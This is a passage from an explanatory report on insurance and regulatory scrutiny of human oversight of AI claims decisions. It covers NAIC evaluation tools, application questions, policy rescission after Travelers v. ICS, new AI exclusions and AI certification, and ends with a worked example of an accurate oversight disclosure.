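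The settlement shows that a regulator can act on weak testing under ordinary consumer protection and lending law, without waiting for an AI law, though a settlement isn't a court's finding that the allegations were true. It also shows why an examiner should look beyond the individual reviewers. Someone checking one loan application would have seen an accurate default rate for a real college and found nothing to correct, because the alleged harm was in the pattern across applicants.

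### Insurers' objections

Insurers' trade groups criticised the Supplement before the pilot began. In a joint letter on the *NAIC Big Data and AI (H) Working Group's AI Systems Evaluation Tool*, eight of them asked for another draft to comment on before any state started. The American Council of Life Insurers wanted a targeted, streamlined tool that focused on outcomes and protected confidentiality (*AI Systems Evaluation Tool 2.0*, 2025). The working group's chair, Nathan Houdek, explained at a February meeting that the pilot was broad on purpose, so that the states could learn what to cut (minutes in NAIC, 2026).

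Some cuts followed. Under version 7.0, an insurer that already has an AI inventory can ask whether the examiner will accept it in place of Exhibit A. Exhibit D now covers only the data in high-risk models. These changes seem harmless, and they spare insurers work from which an examiner would have learned little. The claims company needs most of the remaining records anyway to supervise its own system, though an insurer with dozens of minor AI tools has more reason to complain about the work.

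A more worrying concession now lets regulators exclude some predictive models from the Supplement altogether, including rule-based systems and fixed formulas, on the grounds that the documents insurers file to justify their prices already provide enough oversight. That makes sense for a pricing formula. But the software that Cigna's doctors reportedly relied on when refusing claims in about a second also applied a fixed rule, and a rule for refusing claims doesn't set a price. An examiner should hesitate to use the exclusion for any system that refuses people money.

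The working group also removed a question about testing for "proxy relationships", which industry groups had opposed. A proxy is data that stands in for something else, as a college's default rate might stand in for an applicant's race. States are free to add their own questions, and an examiner looking for a problem like the one alleged at Earnest would have good reason to restore this one.

The industry lost on some points, including the definition of "adverse consumer impact." Trade groups wanted the term to cover only impacts that break regulatory standards, so that lawful premium increases wouldn't count. The August draft had limited a similar term in this way, but version 7.0 doesn't. The insurers have a point that a lawful price rise isn't evidence of a faulty AI, but nobody knows whether a refusal was lawful until somebody has checked. A company that reported only unlawful refusals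 would therefore leave out the ones it had failed to investigate.

Of the objections, confidentiality matters most for the quality of the evidence. The August draft promises to keep insurers' answers confidential as far as each state's law allows. A company that tests its reviewers might have a document showing that they miss 30% of planted errors, while a competitor that never tests has no such document to hand over. If the results could easily become public, managers would have a reason not to test. Examiners can reduce that incentive by protecting honest test results and by treating a lack of test results as a problem in itself.

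## Showing an insurer that oversight works

The claims company sells insurance, but it also has to buy liability insurance to cover damages and legal costs if people sue it for wrongly refusing their claims. Its liability insurer has a financial reason to ask whether the company's human oversight works, because the insurer may have to pay when the oversight fails.

When a company applies for liability insurance, it describes its oversight controls, and the insurer uses the description to decide whether to offer a policy and at what price. The policy then sets the terms, including any conditions the company has to keep meeting and any exclusions for losses the insurer won't pay. If the company makes a claim, the insurer can compare the application and the conditions with the company's records, which may be the first time any outsider has done so.

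### What application forms ask

Many of the questions insurers ask about AI are still basic. Law360's *Best Practices For AI Disclosures In Insurance Applications* describes a Philadelphia Indemnity form on which a business must estimate how much of its revenue comes from AI software and services, and state whether it uses generative AI to produce original content. Neither question is about human review, and the form has no meaningful definition of AI. The claims company could arguably answer "0%" and "no" truthfully, even though an AI makes a recommendation on every claim the company handles.

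The insurance broker Marsh's *2026 Solicitors Proposal Form* is for firms that want professional indemnity insurance, which covers clients' losses from a professional's mistakes. In the risk management questions, Marsh asks whether the firm has an AI policy, and the firm must answer yes or no and give brief details. Marsh asks more specific questions about people checking other people, including whether all fee earners, partners included, are subject to file reviews, and whether a second person must independently verify each payment from a client account before it is made. A firm could truthfully answer yes to the AI question even if nobody followed its policy, and Sullivan & Cromwell had a comprehensive policy when it filed its invented citation.

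Some insurers probably ask for more. One law firm owner told the Law Society Gazette they were amazed by how many questions that year's renewal form asked about AI, including questions about policies, risk plans and what staff were doing with it. *Questions professional indemnity insurers should be asking about their clients' AI usage*, published by the law firm Browne Jacobson in February 2026, advises insurers to find out who is responsible for AI outcomes, how the client will monitor the AI, and whether there is "always a human reviewer for important decisions or work product".

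That last question is relevant, but the claims company could answer "yes" even if its reviewers approved the recommendations without checking them. The liability insurer would learn more by asking how many hours the reviewers have and what share of planted errors they catch.

### When a wrong answer cancels the policy

A misrepresentation is a false statement that an applicant makes to an insurer. It is material if the truth would have affected the insurer's decision to take on the risk. An insurer that discovers a material misrepresentation may ask a court to rescind the policy, which means cancelling it as though it had never existed. Rescission is more drastic than refusing one claim because the policyholder loses cover for every claim under the policy.

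*Travelers v. ICS underscores need to respond carefully*, from the broker Lockton, explains that American insurers can generally rescind a policy even if the applicant unintentionally left out information material to the risk it covers. The information doesn't have to be connected with the claim. Suppose the claims company overstates how many AI recommendations people review, and a customer then sues over bad advice from an employee who never used the AI. The liability insurer might still be able to rescind the policy and refuse to pay, depending on state law.

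In the UK, a business also has to volunteer information. Miller's *Solicitors PII Proposal Form* summarises the Insurance Act 2015 as requiring an applicant to disclose every material circumstance it knows or ought to know, or at least enough to alert a prudent insurer that it should ask more. A British claims company couldn't leave out the 95% of recommendations that nobody reviews just because the form had only one question about AI.

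The British remedies are more proportionate. An insurer can treat the policy as void if the applicant broke the duty deliberately or recklessly, or if the insurer would never have offered the policy had it known the truth. If it would only have charged more, it can reduce its payments in proportion. For example, an insurer that charged £60,000 when it would have charged £100,000 has to pay 60% of each claim.

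Solicitors' clients have extra protection because, as Miller explains, insurers can't use non-disclosure to refuse claims under a solicitor's compulsory minimum cover, though they may charge the firm more or try to recover the money from it. The claims company's customers might have no such protection. If its liability insurer rescinded the policy over a false answer and the company couldn't afford to compensate them itself, customers who had never seen that answer would go without compensation.

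### Travelers v. International Control Services

The closest precedent is a dispute over multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, as well as a password. International Control Services (ICS), an electronics manufacturer, applied to Travelers for cyber insurance in March 2022. According to Insurance Journal (2022), ICS told Travelers it had improved its security after a ransomware attack in December 2020. Its president signed a separate form about the company's use of MFA as part of the application.

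Travelers issued a $1 million policy starting on 4 April. In May, ransomware hit ICS again and the company made a claim. Lockton recounts that Travelers investigated and alleged that ICS had used MFA only to protect its firewall, not a server or its other digital assets. Reed Smith (2022) reports that Travelers refused the claim and then sued to have the whole policy declared void. Travelers said it wouldn't have issued the policy if it had known the truth. Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022) describes the suit, filed on 6 July, as possibly one of the first of its kind.

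ICS gave in seven weeks later, on 26 August, when the two companies jointly asked the court to rescind the policy and declare it "null and void, from its inception". Under their agreement, reported by Insurance Journal (2022), each side would pay its own legal costs, and nobody would have cover under the policy for any past, present or future loss. That included the attack ICS had suffered, which was the kind it had insured against.

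ICS agreed to the outcome, so no judge had to decide whether its answers were false or material, and the case settles little law. It does show that after a loss, an insurer will re-examine a signed statement about a control, and that a policyholder may decide the statement isn't worth defending.

### How far the comparison reaches

Suppose the claims company writes on its application that "all outputs are reviewed by a qualified person", but its reviewers check only 5% of them. ICS allegedly made a similar mistake by using its control on only part of what it had told the insurer it was protecting. In both cases, an investigator could find the gap in records after a loss. The executive who signs the claims company's application might believe the statement, having heard for years that there is a human in the loop.

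The liability insurer would have a harder case than Travelers in some respects, because whether a server requires a second proof of identity is a yes-or-no question, but people can disagree about whether a five-second look is a review. If the company's staff opened all 5,000 recommendations, a court might find the statement true even if they caught hardly any errors. With only 250 reviews in the log, the company can't use that defence, because it claimed to review every recommendation and logged reviews of only 5%.

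The liability insurer would also have to show that the difference was material. Travelers could point out that it required MFA as a condition of cover. Insurers have no comparable minimum for human review of AI, so the claims company could argue that its insurer would have sold it the same policy anyway. That argument is weaker if the insurer asked specifically about review or charged less because of the answer.

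No court appears to have ruled on whether an insurer can rescind a policy because the policyholder overstated its human oversight of AI. Courts may have had few chances to do so. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) quotes Marsh's chief executive, John Doyle, who in October described "very limited claim activity to date" on AI.

### What insurers now exclude

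An accurate application doesn't help if the policy excludes the loss. Older policies seldom mention AI, so it is unclear whether they cover losses from it, which insurers call "silent AI". Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add three optional exclusions drafted by the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy forms for the industry. The insurer W. R. Berkley had already drafted a much broader exclusion.

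| Exclusion | Type of policy | Losses it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (such as defamation) arising out of generative AI |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Only personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI |
| CG 35 08 | Liability for products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage arising out of generative AI |
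| Berkley's "absolute" exclusion | Directors' and officers', professional and fiduciary liability | Nearly any claim connected with AI |

The ISO wordings reproduced in PropertyCasualty360 (2025) define generative AI as a machine-based learning system, trained on data, with the "ability to create content or responses". Wrongly refused claims mostly cause financial loss, which general liability policies don't usually cover anyway. But suppose a family spends the winter in a damp house because the claims company refused to pay for a burst pipe, and a child falls ill. The illness is a bodily injury, and a liability insurer using CG 40 47 could argue that it arose out of generative AI. If the AI wrote the refusal letter, it probably meets the definition. If it produced only the word "refuse" and a number, lawyers could dispute whether that is a response.

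Berkley's exclusion, which National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* prints in full, leaves less room for dispute. It applies to claims arising out of "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence", and its definition of AI includes systems that make recommendations or decisions. It expressly excludes governance failures, such as inadequate AI procedures or training, and claims about a company's statements on how it uses AI. Under this wording, Berkley could refuse to pay if customers sued the claims company for training its reviewers too little, or if shareholders sued it for advertising "human-reviewed decisions".

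Neither the ISO nor the Berkley exclusion has an exception for outputs that a person has reviewed. A company whose reviewers catch every error gets the same exclusion as one with no reviewers. Its oversight will still reduce its losses, but won't restore the cover unless the company negotiates different terms.

Those negotiations may be worthwhile. Haynes Boone, a law firm, found a policy that excludes claims "in any way involving" the policyholder's use of generative AI, and suggests that such wording is often negotiable. Jones Day's *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026) recommends asking for an exception for incidental use. That would help a builder who uses AI only to edit emails, but the claims company uses AI for its main business, so it would need an exception for errors in claims decisions. Its test results would be a good argument for one. Jones Day also says that courts interpret exclusions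 narrowly and that many traditional policies still cover AI losses. Both firms are advising policyholders, and an insurer's lawyers might be less optimistic.

Nobody yet knows how widely insurers will use the new exclusions. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) quotes an insurance lawyer who was seeing more insurers ask state regulators for permission to use the ISO forms but couldn't yet tell how many would adopt them. Rough Notes, a trade magazine, lists AIG, Chubb, Great American and QBE alongside Berkley as insurers with wording that restricts AI claims. Reports conflict on whether cyber insurance covers AI-related losses. Independent Agent's *Artificial Intelligence Exclusions Are Creeping into Insurance* reports that it still does, while National Law Review describes insurers amending many cyber policies to exclude risks such as algorithmic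 bias. The claims company will have to reread its policy at every renewal.

Brokers have objected to the broadest exclusions. Doyle warned that they could cause "real confusion and uncertainty", and a colleague at Marsh argued that it will be impossible to separate AI from the other causes of many losses. Brokers have an interest in policies that clients want to buy, but the point about separating causes is sound. For example, if a reviewer with 65 seconds approves the AI's wrong recommendation, the AI, the reviewer and whoever set the workload all contributed to the loss.

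### Policies written for AI

Some insurers now sell cover specifically for AI. National Law Review names Munich Re and the start-up Armilla, which works with the Lloyd's insurance market. Others add AI to an existing policy with a sublimit, a lower maximum payment for one kind of loss. The law firm Fenwick says exclusions are still more common than explicit cover.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) has gone furthest in connecting insurance with oversight. It launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors and plans to combine insurance, audits and certification for AI agents (Fortune, 2025). According to Schellman, an audit firm that assesses companies against AIUC's standard, AIUC-1, the standard's requirements include monitoring, human review of flagged harmful outputs, named owners, formal approval processes and plans for when the AI fails.

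These requirements are sensible, but reviewing flagged outputs is a limited safeguard against wrong decisions. A plausible letter about gradual wear in a pipe is unlikely to be flagged, so nobody would review it under that requirement.

Whether certification is reliable depends partly on who loses money when it is wrong. Zeltser compares AIUC with the credit rating agencies that took fees from the firms whose products they rated, an arrangement that contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that they also insure the agents they certify, so a lax audit would cost them money. This does distinguish AIUC from the rating agencies, as long as it keeps enough of the risk itself. Zeltser also warns that, for some controls requiring judgement, a company can meet AIUC-1 with documents alone. Anyone relying on a certificate should therefore check which agent,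 model versions and data the auditor tested, and how.

### Conditions, and what happens at claim time

Between buying the policy and making a claim, the company has to keep any promises it made in the policy. For example, it might give a warranty that a person will review every denial before the letter goes out. Under the UK's Insurance Act 2015, breaking a warranty generally suspends the cover until the company fixes the breach. If a storm doubles the number of claims it receives and a manager lets 50 denials go out unreviewed, the company could have no cover for those 50, which are the denials most likely to contain uncorrected errors. It should therefore promise only the level of review it can keep up when claims surge.

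An article on Mondaq about continuous monitoring expects insurers to rely more on such measurable promises, and on data about error rates, drift and human overrides. It suggests that monitoring could become a minimum control for AI, as MFA did for cyber insurance, and that insurers will have to judge how good the monitoring is as well as whether it exists. (Override rates alone would prove little.)

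Better records can help the claims company prove at claim time that it kept its promises, by showing which software version recommended a denial, who reviewed it and what the reviewer opened. But the liability insurer can use the same records against the company. Mondaq predicts disputes over gaps in logs, slow responses to alerts and problems that were visible in the data before the company applied for cover. If the denial rate for older homes had already been rising for four weeks when the executive signed the application, the liability insurer will ask why nobody mentioned it.

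As with examiners, this could discourage companies from testing their reviewers, especially in Britain, where they may have to disclose a poor result without being asked. Insurers can counter this by charging more, or offering less cover, when a company has no test results.

### Whether insurers will enforce better oversight

There is a good argument that insurers could enforce oversight more effectively than regulators do. They can charge more for weak controls, refuse cover or insist on changes at each renewal, without waiting for a new law. Cyber insurance is an encouraging example. JD Supra (2022) reports that after the ransomware attack on the Colonial Pipeline in May 2021, more insurers began to require multi-factor authentication as a condition of cover.

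Lexon, which insures lawyers in Queensland, Australia, already gives firms a discount for reviewing their own work, though its scheme isn't specific to AI. Under the terms in the Queensland Law Society's *Professional Indemnity Insurance Renewing & New Practice Questionnaire 2026/27* (2026), a firm gets 15% off its basic insurance levy if it reviews four files for every author every two months. A named person must confirm each round of reviews. Lexon may select firms at random and ask them to show that they did the reviews, and a firm that breaks the terms may have to repay money.

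This is much stronger than asking whether a firm has a policy, but the discount may not cover the cost. Suppose a firm has ten authors and so needs 240 half-hour reviews a year. If its levy is A$60,000, it saves A$9,000 for 120 hours of work, or A$75 an hour. A senior lawyer's time probably costs more than that, so the reviews would also have to prevent some mistakes to be worth the expense. The random checks are also designed to confirm that reviews took place, so they don't show how many errors the reviewers caught.

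Insurers' interests don't fully match those of the people an AI harms. A liability insurer pays when somebody makes a claim against the policyholder. If 40 families accept wrongful denials and never complain, the insurer pays nothing, so it has little financial reason to look for them, though a regulator can.

Insurers could instead exclude AI altogether or ask only for a written policy. Gallagher, a broker, reports that insurers increasingly treat the lack of a written AI policy as a risk factor. Writing a policy is much cheaper than hiring 14 more reviewers. An insurer that asks harder questions may also lose customers to a competitor that doesn't.

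In late 2026, the sceptics have the better evidence. Insurers have drafted exclusions faster than they have developed ways to measure oversight, and the forms described here include little about whether reviewers catch errors. That could change as AI claims accumulate, just as cyber insurers tightened their requirements in response to ransomware. For now, an insurer's willingness to cover a company isn't evidence that the company's oversight works.

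### Rewriting the answer

The claims company can still make its own application accurate. Its draft answer is "All AI outputs are reviewed by a qualified person." Nearly every word causes trouble:

| Words in the draft | What the liability insurer may assume | What the company's records show |
|---|---|---|
| "All" | Every recommendation | 250 of 5,000 a week |
| "AI outputs" | Every AI system the company uses | Only the claims system |
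| "are reviewed" | Before the decision takes effect, and well enough to catch errors | Afterwards, and reviewers catch about 70% of planted errors |
| "a qualified person" | Someone trained to check this system | Experienced claims staff, whose training the company should describe |

Law360's advice is to agree a definition of AI with the insurer, tie the answer to specific dates and admit what the company couldn't find out from its suppliers. An accurate version might read:

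> Our claims system uses AI to recommend whether to pay home insurance claims and how much. From 1 July to 30 September 2026, it made about 5,000 recommendations a week. Three claims reviewers, trained on the system's known failures, checked a random 250 a week (5%) after the decisions took effect. The other 95% had no individual human review. In a four-week test in September, the reviewers caught 42 of 60 planted errors. We estimate that about 2% of the AI's recommendations were wrong. The system owner can suspend the AI without further approval and did so in a drill on 14 September. This answer doesn't cover AI in our other suppliers' software. We have asked them about it, and two haven't replied.

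The liability insurer may respond by raising the price or requiring a person to review every denial. The company's three reviewers have time to do this, so the company could offer these reviews in return for better terms. Until the reviews begin, it should describe them as a plan with a start date. Under the British rules that Miller summarises, a statement of fact must be substantially correct, while a statement of expectation must be made in good faith.

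Before signing, the executive should have the system owner check every figure against the records, and should ask the reviewers whether the description matches their work. Marsh's form has spaces for naming the people whose knowledge counts and explaining how the firm gathered its answers. The company should keep that evidence with a copy of the application, and find out whether it has to tell the liability insurer if the number of reviews falls during the year.
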